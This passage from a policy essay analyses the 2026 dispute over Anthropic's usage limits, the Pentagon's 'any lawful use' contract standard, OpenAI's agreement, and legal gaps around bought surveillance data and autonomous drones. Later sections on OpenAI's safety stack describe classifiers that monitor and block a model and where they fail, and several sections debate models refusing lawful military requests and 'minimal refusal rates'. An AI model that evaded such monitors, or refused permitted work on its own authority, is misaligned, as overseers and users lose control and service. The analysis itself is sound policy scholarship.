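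A better objection is that Congress already knows about these purchases. Amodei himself mentions that members of both parties oppose them. He takes the lack of a ban as a sign that Congress is slow, but the department could take it as a decision to leave the practice legal. If Anthropic makes its own reading a condition of sale, it adds a policy that Congress has not passed, which is what Michael complained about.

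Amodei concedes that the arrangement is "not tenable" in the long term and wants Congress to act. Asked how Congress could catch up if AI keeps improving so quickly, he said it would need to catch up only once, because the serious issues are few. That seems optimistic, since models with new abilities could easily create new issues.

#### A category of use or an operation

Anthropic denies wanting any part in military operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". Hegseth, however, claimed that the company wanted "veto power" over operations.

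Amodei's distinction works well in clear cases. A company that won't supply fully autonomous weapons is not choosing targets. In unclear cases, someone has to decide whether the restriction applies. A laser that shoots down drones without human approval could count as a fully autonomous weapon or as a base defense that Anthropic would permit. A company that settles this during an attack is making something close to an operational decision, even if it never wanted to.

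The contract could let the department interpret the restriction and let the company end the relationship afterwards. That would deal with Michael's emergency, but the restriction would then be only as strict as the department wanted. For this reason, Amodei rejected draft terms containing phrases such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". The two sides could perhaps have agreed on a list of defensive uses, but they would still have disagreed over who interprets the restriction in other cases.

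### Leaving the decision to Congress

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Harvard law student David Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines and calls the government's response an abuse of power, but he thinks the company should not have been the one to set them. Its leaders are unelected, and the public can't hold them accountable for rules that affect almost 350 million Americans. A new chief executive could quietly revise those rules. If the military broke them, Anthropic probably wouldn't find out, and a court would be reluctant to interfere with a president's military operations.

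Gantt also thinks that private limits remove the pressure for public ones, and that an illusion of protection is worse than a visible lack of it. He argues that if the department had accepted Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans. He points to the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate investigation that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Public anger led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

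The record partly supports him, since Anthropic's restrictions applied for about two years and the public argument began only when the department objected to them. But the public can't see a lack of protection on a classified network either. The Church Committee exposed spying that had already happened, so the delay harmed the people under surveillance. And in 2026, a company's refusal led senators to question Hegseth and Michael in public.

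Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raises a different objection in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). She worries that companies now make wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations", both when their models recommend targets and when they choose the safeguards. Under the law of war, a state must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions in attack and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If a company's training affects which buildings appear on a target list, the company has had some influence on those judgments. Bechrakis (2026) adds in *Code of War* that responsibility for an unlawful strike becomes harder to assign, because design choices made long before the attack may have contributed to it.

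Khlaaf's objection applies to Anthropic, but it doesn't prove Hegseth right. If safeguards are the state's obligation, the state has to write and test them, and a contract clause that permits any lawful use is no substitute. Michael does say he wants guardrails "tuned for military applications".

Legislation would be the most legitimate source of limits, but Congress may take years to pass any. Until it does, people who want Congress to decide still have to choose between the vendor's restrictions and the department's discretion. Congress also answers only to Americans, so a statute might not protect foreigners. Rosen, like Dorsey and colleagues, observes that Anthropic's surveillance limit doesn't protect them.

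### A bomb sold with a condition

If a manufacturer sold the military guided bombs on condition that nobody drop them on a city, many people who support Anthropic's red lines would find that condition presumptuous. Elected officials are accountable for the bombing, and the law of war already regulates it in detail. The manufacturer may decline to make bombs, but it can't plausibly claim that they work less well over cities or that the law hasn't caught up with them.

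Now suppose the condition is that nobody uses the bombs above a certain temperature, because the fuse becomes unstable. Nobody would call that a corporatocracy. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is mostly a reliability condition like this one, and it should end once the models are reliable enough and someone has settled how to oversee the weapons. Its surveillance limit is closer to the ban on bombing cities, because it is a moral judgment about something the product does well. The case for that limit therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the law is out of date.

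Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's terms were "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison exaggerates, because Anthropic ruled out two kinds of use, not particular targets. When CBS raised a similar comparison, Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, while AI is new and changes very quickly. His answer is fair on reliability but weak on surveillance, where the dispute is over what the government should be allowed to do.

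The department's position is strongest if the manufacturer forbids using its bombs to defend Taiwan. The company has the same right to decline as before, but if nobody else makes a comparable bomb, its restriction changes US foreign policy, which is what Luckey fears. If three competitors make one, the company mostly just loses a customer. The democratic objection to a vendor's restriction therefore gets stronger as the military becomes more dependent on that vendor. Congress could also step in, which would be easier with bombs than with AI because bombs change slowly enough for a statute to stay relevant.

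### A vendor with looser limits than the law

A vendor could instead have no usage policy and train its model to carry out any request, even an unlawful one. The department's argument gives no reason to object, because this vendor takes no choice away from elected officials and an illegal act remains illegal whether or not the model helps with it. Michael's complaint about companies that go beyond what Congress requires doesn't apply to a vendor that does less.

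Laws rely on people to obey and enforce them, but this vendor's software would replace some of the people who might refuse an unlawful order.

Anthropic's argument also allows for a vendor that builds in few safeguards. Amodei defended his company's terms by saying that companies can offer "different products under different principles", and this vendor could defend its own terms the same way. A buyer that dislikes refusals will choose its product. Only a rule that binds every vendor, or the department itself, would prevent this, so the case for legislation is strongest here. Khlaaf's objection applies too, because a company that leaves out safeguards is still making a decision about how a state fights.

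No known vendor fits this description exactly. The closest evidence is a contract document describing OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", which Khlaaf takes to mean little or no safeguards. Both parties call the document a draft, though a Justice Department lawyer initially confirmed it as the signed version.

Even if OpenAI had agreed, a low refusal rate could be lawful. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, a normal task for an army at war. The phrase "low refusal rate" could describe a model that refuses only unlawful requests or one that refuses almost nothing, and a useful standard would have to distinguish between the two.

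### Refusal, punishment and reliance

Anthropic's right to refuse doesn't prove that its refusal protects the public, though its supporters sometimes argue as if it did. The government also can't justify punishing Anthropic just because a company isn't a legislature, as critics sometimes suggest.

A vendor may generally refuse military work, in whole or in part. Michael and Amodei both accept that a company may stay out of it altogether, and Tillipman shows that partial restrictions are common. The main exception is that the government may legally compel a company in an emergency. According to Gizmodo, Luckey defends a broad version of this power and cites President Truman's order to take over the railroads. But if the objection to Anthropic is that only elected officials should make policy, the government should override a refusal through a law that Congress passed for that purpose, and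 within that law's limits.

Punishing a supplier needs a separate justification from ending its contract. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, threatened both to end the partnership and to deem Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a government can end a partnership without declaring the company a risk. Rosen notes that the department could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic, thinks the practical worry about a supplier's restrictions could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract.

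The best defense of going further is that the department was protecting itself. Michael told senators that Anthropic's terms and its question about the Maduro raid had shown it was not a "reliable partner". That is a reason to stop depending on the company, and perhaps to keep its model out of contractors' military work, a point on which the two courts disagreed, but not to threaten its civilian business. Michael also testified that the department had blocked all updates to Claude after the designation, which removed the risk of a change during a battle, but he thought the model might still refuse requests because of its training.

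The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), offers a more sweeping defense. He argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that keeps the final say over its use is building a rival to the US military, and must accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it. Wiblin replies that governments may behave this way, but that doesn't make it right. He adds that a government with this fear would regulate every AI company, not just the one that objected to a contract. The second reply is stronger because it applies even if Thompson is right about the danger.

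Punishment also affects future bargaining. Tillipman expects that if negotiating can get companies blacklisted, they will accept whatever terms the government proposes, including terms that are bad for the government. When Senator Kelly asked whether other vendors had agreed because they saw what happened to Anthropic, Michael said "Absolutely not", then conceded that OpenAI might be an exception.

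The public shouldn't rely on a vendor's refusal even when the vendor is right. A YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites found Americans almost twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from buying other models. The public also can't easily tell what a vendor's military model will refuse. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, including when it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but the legal article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplied to the Department of Defense.

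## What "any lawful use" permits

The fourth premise is that the limits on military AI are mostly promises. In most of its new AI agreements, the Department of Defense makes the central promise, which is to use the model only lawfully. How much that protects people depends on what the law forbids, which in some areas is surprisingly little.

### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's order to adopt this standard is one sentence in a six-page strategy memo for making the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). In the memo, issued on January 9, he gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to carry out the order. By then the eight companies with classified-network agreements had accepted similar wording, but it is unclear how many smaller contracts the department had rewritten.

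Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". New contract language alone can't achieve this, because a model may still refuse a request that the contract permits. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets Hegseth's requirement as covering a vendor's technical controls as well as its contract terms.

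Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. That reading is roughly right for weapons, but surveillance falls under a different body of law, which has much wider gaps.

In the same memo, Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute. He also told the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo. His stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A promise to obey the law limits the military less if many of the relevant limits are department policies that a board can waive.

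### The attempt to extend the standard to civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed stricter terms in March 2026. The draft clause in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

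The second provision went beyond the military's contract language, which stops a vendor from forbidding a lawful use but does not require the model to carry it out. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain their models. Apparently, a vendor would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy but could have left trained refusals in place. This distinction would have been hard to apply because developers train many of their policies into the model.

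Kelsey Hayes, a government-contracts lawyer, told FedScoop that the attempt to put the government's preferences above vendors' commercial terms was "jaw-dropping" (*GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*). GSA gave companies more time to respond, then published a new draft on June 17. The new draft dropped both provisions and limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

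GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the main changes since June and doesn't mention that either of the two provisions was restored, so both have probably stayed out. Vendors must tell the government within seven days if a change to a model materially weakens its safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

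GSA has not made "any lawful use" the default for civilian agencies, but the wording could still come back. GSA issued the current clause as a "class deviation", a policy that lasts until the agency rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that such a rulemaking will follow.

### The OpenAI agreement, clause by clause

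OpenAI published part of its February 27 agreement with the department, which makes it the best public example of the standard in a military contract. The first provision lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

The most detailed criticism of the wording is *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, and Luke Versweyveld, a specialist in contract law. They argue that everything after "all lawful purposes" adds almost nothing, because the military decides what its operations require and could probably write the safety protocols too. They quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called the additional wording "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who agreed with him.

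#### "Independently direct"

Under the next provision, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". It also will not take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules require a person to approve. OpenAI says the contract, existing law and its technical controls together rule out fully autonomous weapons.

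Howard and Versweyveld reply that the condition cancels the ban, since the ban applies only where the rules already forbid the model to direct a weapon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the ban has slightly more effect. He reads it as requiring the department to follow its own policies as well as the law, but the department can change those policies whenever it wants.

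Bullock's reading seems better, because breaking an internal policy would not necessarily breach a contract that said only "any lawful use". But the words "human control" weaken the provision further. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires human *judgment*, and US officials have long insisted that this can mean deciding how, when and where to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. A government lawyer could argue that the policy never requires human control and that the ban therefore never applies.

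#### "Consistent with applicable laws"

On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The quoted sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and cites the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978.

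Tillipman sees two ways to read that opening. It could reinforce the ban by listing the laws as further reasons for it, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that those laws already prohibit. She thinks the second reading fits the agreement better, because OpenAI defined its other limits in terms of laws and policies that the government interprets. Anthropic had asked for prohibitions that did not depend on such laws or policies.

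OpenAI could reasonably respond that if the sentence bans only illegal surveillance, it has no effect, and courts generally avoid reading any part of a contract that way. But a government lawyer will interpret the clause first, and a court might not see it for years.

#### "Intentionally"

Without the word "intentionally" in the ban, the department would accidentally breach its contract every day, because an analyst looking for a foreign spy will come across Americans who phoned the spy. But Tillipman is concerned that the word makes compliance depend on how officials describe a task. If they ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it produces files on 5,000 Americans, they can say they never set out to watch any of them.

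The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, has a record of using this kind of language. In 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. He said no, and then "not wittingly". Within three months, leaked documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, explains that officials called filling a database "gathering" and used "collecting" only for searching it.

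OpenAI also announced that the department had agreed to keep its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using the company's services without a new agreement. This may be the most useful part of the amendment, because it is much easier to tell which agency has an account than what an analyst intended. However, the restriction may not cover intelligence work outside those agencies. Combatant commands have their own intelligence staff, who already use language models in Maven.

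#### The law at signing or the law in force

OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the military must keep to current standards even if the rules change. When someone asked whether "applicable law" meant the law on the day of signing, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that was the company's intent.

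According to Howard and Versweyveld, the published text does not achieve this, because American courts take such phrases to mean the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), healthy savings institutions had taken over failing ones in return for favorable accounting rules, and had promised to comply with "all applicable statutes". Congress then abolished the accounting rules, and the Supreme Court held that the new law applied to the institutions, although the government could owe them damages. A company that wants the old law to govern needs a "freezing clause", and the published text doesn't contain one.

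Some of their other cases prove less than they suggest. In 1911, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against the Mottleys, a couple who had received free rail passes for life as compensation for an accident, because Congress had since banned free passes. The ruling shows that a contract can't keep something legal after Congress forbids it. OpenAI's customers and critics mostly worry about the opposite case, in which the rules get looser. The ruling wouldn't prevent the military from promising to keep to an older, stricter standard, just as it accepted Anthropic's extra restrictions in 2025. OpenAI could have obtained such a promise, but the contract would have to state it.

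The closest the contract comes to freezing the rules as of a given date is its sentence about DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, January 25, 2023. Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence only describes the directive and imposes no obligation. OpenAI could answer that the parties had no reason to include the date if they meant whatever version was in force. That argument is reasonable, but because the sentence is about testing weapons before deployment, winning it would freeze the testing standard and little else.

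### First example: scoring Americans from bought data

Suppose an intelligence office buys the location histories, browsing records and purchases of millions of Americans from data brokers, and has a model score each person's loyalty to the government. Astral Codex Ten used a loyalty score as its example in March 2026 and concluded that it was lawful.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so officials usually need a warrant to enter a home or tap a phone. But since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that people generally lose this protection for records they share with a company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required police to get a warrant for a suspect's past phone locations. The contributors apply this exception to bought location data too, which goes further than the ruling, because in *Carpenter* the authorities had demanded the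 records from phone companies. Government lawyers argue that buying data is not a search, because a broker will sell the same data to anybody. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't think it needed a warrant for phone location data it bought.

FISA does not cover buying records from a broker, because it mainly governs how the government intercepts communications. Officials need an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In 2008 Congress let them target foreigners abroad without individual orders, which also collects messages from the Americans those foreigners talk to. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from simply handing customer records to the government, but it does not cover brokers who get similar information from apps. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court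 order for many government purchases from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it.

Intelligence agencies have internal rules on how long they may keep information about Americans and what they may search it for. These rules also cover data the agencies buy, but the executive branch wrote them and can change them.

The loyalty score may still be illegal for a reason the contributors do not discuss. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. A score based on who attends protests would be hard to reconcile with that law. Officials would find it easier to defend a score presented as a measure of something else, such as the likelihood of leaking secrets. "Any lawful use" might therefore exclude the most alarming version of the project but permit another that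 used the same data on the same people.

AI makes the project practical, as Amodei warned. A keyword search for a dissident's name misses messages that refer to the dissident without using the name, but a model could read every message and work out whom it was about.

OpenAI's March amendment probably rules out the loyalty score on its own models, because scoring a whole population would be deliberate. Press accounts also describe a sentence that extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. If those accounts are right, the department accepted a restriction from OpenAI that goes beyond the law, days after it had punished Anthropic for insisting on one. OpenAI's restriction was easier to accept because the government keeps more control over its interpretation. The department could also run the project on another company's model if that company's contract permits any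 lawful use and has no similar exception.

### Second example: an armed drone with its model in the cloud

OpenAI supplies its models to the department only through the cloud. It says this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data center could steer a drone over a radio link, as human pilots have done for decades.

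They are right, although the link does impose a limit. An enemy can jam it, which is one reason makers of military drones put software on board. A cloud-only model would pilot a drone poorly against a well-equipped army. It would work much better where nobody was jamming the signal, such as over an American city, so the technical limit is weakest where a coup or a crackdown would take place.

Directive 3000.09 allows such a drone under some conditions. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", which the US government has called a "flexible term" whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

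The directive classifies a weapon by whether a person or the model chooses the target. If the officer picks out one truck and the model flies the drone and fires, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the officer orders the model to destroy any missile launcher it finds in a certain valley over the next two hours. Senior officials would normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fielded it. The department could then say that the officer had exercised appropriate judgment by setting the place, time and type of target.

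It could also say that the model had not "independently" directed anything, because it was following an officer's instructions. Under that reading, the OpenAI contract would permit the second drone as well as the first. The argument would be harder to defend if the officer had told the model only to "weaken the enemy's air defenses," but the directive sets no minimum level of human involvement that would settle the question.

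These conditions still offer some protection. The directive requires realistic testing and legal review, and a drone that kept hitting farm vehicles should fail. The law of war applies whether a person or a model chooses the target, so "any lawful use" never permits a deliberate attack on civilians. But Hegseth's January memo also calls for new models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for such tests.

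A 2023 law requires the department to tell the defense committees in Congress within 30 days if it rewrites the directive, but it does not need their approval. The deputy defense secretary can already waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force when OpenAI signed, so the January 2026 memo had not replaced it. It is less clear whether the department has revised it since then. The department may not need to, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive the directive's requirements, and the public might never learn of the waiver.

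### Who decides what is lawful

"Any lawful use" excludes wiretapping an American at home without a court order, deliberately bombing civilians and, with some exceptions, using soldiers as police. It permits uses that no law addresses, including some that only AI made possible. Most difficult cases depend on rules like those in the table, and the executive branch can change half of them on its own.

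| Rule | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches | The Supreme Court by reinterpreting it, or Congress and the states by amending the Constitution |
| FISA and the Privacy Act | Interception of communications, and records of protected speech | Congress |
| Executive orders and agency rules on intelligence | How agencies keep and search data on Americans | The president and the agencies, with the attorney general's approval for some rules |
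| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | The Department of Defense |

Someone has to interpret a rule even when its text stays the same. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter" at the moment of use, since a vendor that disagrees can usually only object afterwards. Altman told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," so he seems to accept this arrangement.

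The government's view of what is lawful can be wrong for a long time. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he had inherent power to authorize bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Some Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, and the government later moved it under FISA with the FISA court's approval. In May 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it that year. Under the government's reading of the law, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would have covered the program for about 14 years.

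## Kinds of safeguard and who can enforce them

A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves room for other safeguards. For example, a vendor can publicly announce a rule against using its model for mass surveillance of Americans, put the rule in the usage policy its customers accept, or negotiate it into one customer's contract. The vendor can also build technical controls, such as software that blocks certain requests, or station its own staff with the military's users. The Department of Defense can adopt the rule as internal policy, and Congress can make it a statute.

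The table shows roughly how each kind of safeguard works for a model on a classified network.

| Safeguard | Who interprets it | Who can change it | Who would see a breach | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The vendor | The vendor, at any time | Employees or journalists, if someone tells them | Bad publicity, perhaps resignations |
| Usage policy | The vendor, though the user decides first | The vendor, or both sides once it is part of a contract | The military user, and perhaps the integrator | The vendor can complain or stop supplying new models |
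| Contract prohibition | The department first, a court much later | Both sides, by amendment | The military user, and perhaps the integrator | A dispute, termination or a claim for money |
| Technical control | The vendor, when it trains the model or writes the filter | Whoever trains the model or runs the software | Whoever can read the software's records | The control may block the request immediately |
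| Vendor staff on site | The employees and their managers | The vendor or the department, since either can end the posting | The employees, for work the military shows them | They can object or tell colleagues with clearance |
| Departmental policy | The department's lawyers | The department | Officers and inspectors | Discipline, or a waiver |
| Statute | Government lawyers first, courts later | Congress | Officials, then Congress or the public if someone tells them | Lawsuits, prosecutions or cuts in funding |

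The fourth premise, that the limits on military AI are mostly promises, applies to public statements, usage policies, contract prohibitions and departmental policy, but not to statutes or technical controls. Statutes bind the department whether or not it agrees, and technical controls can stop a request without anyone's cooperation at the time.

Almost no statutes restrict autonomous weapons. Warren pointed out to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and asked whether he planned to change the directive that governs them. The red line on autonomous weapons therefore depends on the other kinds of safeguard.

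A public statement can also make a limit sound firmer than it is in the contract. One of OpenAI's red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects this restriction. But the published clause bans only using the technology to "independently" direct such weapons, and only where existing rules require human control.

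### When the government breaks the contract

If OpenAI learned that an Army command had used its model to compile files on American protesters, in breach of contract, the company's options would depend on the type of contract it had signed.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, and the Contract Disputes Act governs disputes over them. Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, explains that a contractor must typically keep performing the contract while it pursues a claim. If it wins, it usually gets money, months or years after the disputed use. This would be a poor remedy in the case of the files, because the protesters suffered the harm and OpenAI might struggle to show that it had lost anything.

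The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements. The two sides may copy its procedures or invent their own, but a vendor has only the contractual remedies it negotiated. A vendor with a strong bargaining position could obtain, for example, the right to suspend service as soon as it finds a breach, while one in a hurry might obtain very little. OpenAI negotiated its February agreement in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed.

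OpenAI did not say which type of contract it had signed, but it was probably an other transaction agreement. The papers The Intercept obtained treat the February deal as an amendment to the company's July 2025 agreement, which was of that type. The excerpts OpenAI published contain no procedure for disputes.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. Tillipman points out that termination would come after the misuse and would mean withdrawing the technology entirely. Every military command would lose access, even if only one had violated the terms. OpenAI might also have to give notice and allow the department time to correct the breach, but the contract's terms on this are secret.

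The government might not let a vendor leave, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was available.

Still, a contract clause that only repeats the law can be useful, because it gives the vendor its own grounds to object. In Washington Technology, Tillipman distinguishes the scope of a restriction from its enforceability. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of the protesters' Fourth Amendment rights. But if its contract requires the department to respect the Fourth Amendment, the company can complain that the department broke the agreement. This helps only if the vendor finds out about the violation and is willing to quarrel with a customer that blacklisted its competitor.

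Contracts can do more when a government wants to restrain the vendor. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, argues that states should include law-of-war requirements in their purchasing. A state could exclude any product that fails specific legal tests, and score products higher if their decisions are easier to trace and audit. The contract could oblige the manufacturer to accept a new legal review whenever an update substantially changes the system, and to make any changes the review required.

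This is a sensible way to make weapons more reliable, and it applies while engineers can still change a design cheaply. But it depends on a government that wants the restrictions, because all the duties in her proposal fall on the manufacturer and the state could waive them. The duties would also do little to stop officials from misusing a system that worked perfectly.

### What an integrator does to the vendor's rights

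When a model reaches the military through an integrator, there are usually at least two contracts, one between the department and the integrator and one between the integrator and the vendor. The vendor's rights may then depend mostly on its contract with the integrator, even if it also has a direct agreement with the department.

Anthropic was in this position. The department's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and Emil Michael's risk memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If a military analyst had broken the policy, Anthropic's most obvious complaint would have been against the company that supplied the analyst's software. That company earns its money from the Pentagon, so it would have had little reason to investigate its customer.

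A vendor can ask the integrator how the military is using its model, but when an Anthropic executive asked about the Maduro raid, the government used the question as evidence against the company. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, argued to Judge Rita Lin in July that no company executive has any business questioning how and why the military uses its technology. Harlow added that the question alone had also worried the prime contractor.

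Michael may have had good reason to dislike the question if the operation was still secret. But if a vendor can't see how the military uses its model, asking is one of the few ways to check that the military is following the vendor's terms. After this case, a cautious company may decide not to ask.

### OpenAI's safety stack

Technical controls are the strongest candidate for a safeguard that works in time. These controls usually start with training the model to refuse certain requests. The vendor may then add classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a large one and may be able to block it from acting. A classifier might check an analyst's request before the main model receives it, then check the answer before the analyst sees it.

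OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents this as the main advantage of its deal. The company supplies its models only through the cloud and runs the safety stack itself. It can update the classifiers and use them to "independently verify" that nobody has crossed its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company promises not to supply models with their guardrails off.

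OpenAI also claims that other AI companies weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that monitoring of Claude Gov was limited, which partly supports this claim. But Claude Gov also kept its training, so it had more protection than a usage policy alone.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, its safeguards should be much better at stopping forbidden requests than Anthropic's were. It is less clear how well OpenAI can verify compliance. On a classified network, only employees with clearances could look at a suspicious request. OpenAI has not said how many such employees it has, whether they can read everything that users type, or whether the department can keep some work from them. Saying they are "in the loop" could mean that they review requests as they arrive, or only that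 they advise on the next update.

A classifier also evaluates text, and the text of a request may not show its forbidden purpose. An analyst who asks for a summary of 200 phone calls might be investigating a foreign spy or the organizer of a protest in Ohio, and the two requests could look almost identical.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that military users make a million requests a day and ten of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find nine violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it only flags requests, cleared staff have to review more than 1,000 a day to find the nine violations. If it blocks them, it stops about 1,000 legitimate military requests every day.

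Staff on site could help tell them apart, because a person who knows the unit may understand what a request is for. But OpenAI's engineers are there to make the system useful, and they see only the work the unit shows them. An engineer who discovered a serious breach could tell cleared colleagues, but telling a journalist about classified work could be a crime.

### When a control blocks a lawful request

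The department may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence if a classifier blocks a lawful request.

Each side could find support in the published text. It requires use of the system to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are part of those protocols. The same sentence mentions "operational requirements", so the department could reply that its mission required the blocked request. Which argument is stronger probably depends on unpublished parts of the contract, such as any terms on whether the department can order OpenAI to change a filter.

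In his January memo, Hegseth called for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, which suggests what the department would want. Altman seems to expect some friction. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the department it would do whatever the department wanted.

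If he is right, the outcome may depend less on the contract than on how good the alternatives are. An officer whose request ChatGPT blocks can try Grok, if the unit has both. The filter would still have kept OpenAI out of something it objected to, but it would not have helped the person whose phone records the officer wanted to search. It would protect that person only if every other model the officer could use had a similar filter, or if none of them could do the task.

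### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A dispute about OpenAI's contract papers concerns how often its military models may refuse. The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked the department for only final, signed documents, excluding drafts. None of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

One of them is an updated version of the OpenAI contract, numbered P00003. The deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", but it does not specify which requests they should stop refusing. A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003. The dispute is over whether that version contained the released text.

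The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the news site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

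OpenAI denies agreeing to the wording. According to Evans, the department proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it and the department took it out. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft but couldn't explain why the department had released it. He promised a full account, but he later stopped answering questions.

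OpenAI's denial is clear and specific, and an office processing hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong version. Bliss's denial is narrower. It covers only one phrase in active contracts, and other wording could have the same effect. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it, so the public can't check what, if anything, replaced the disputed wording.

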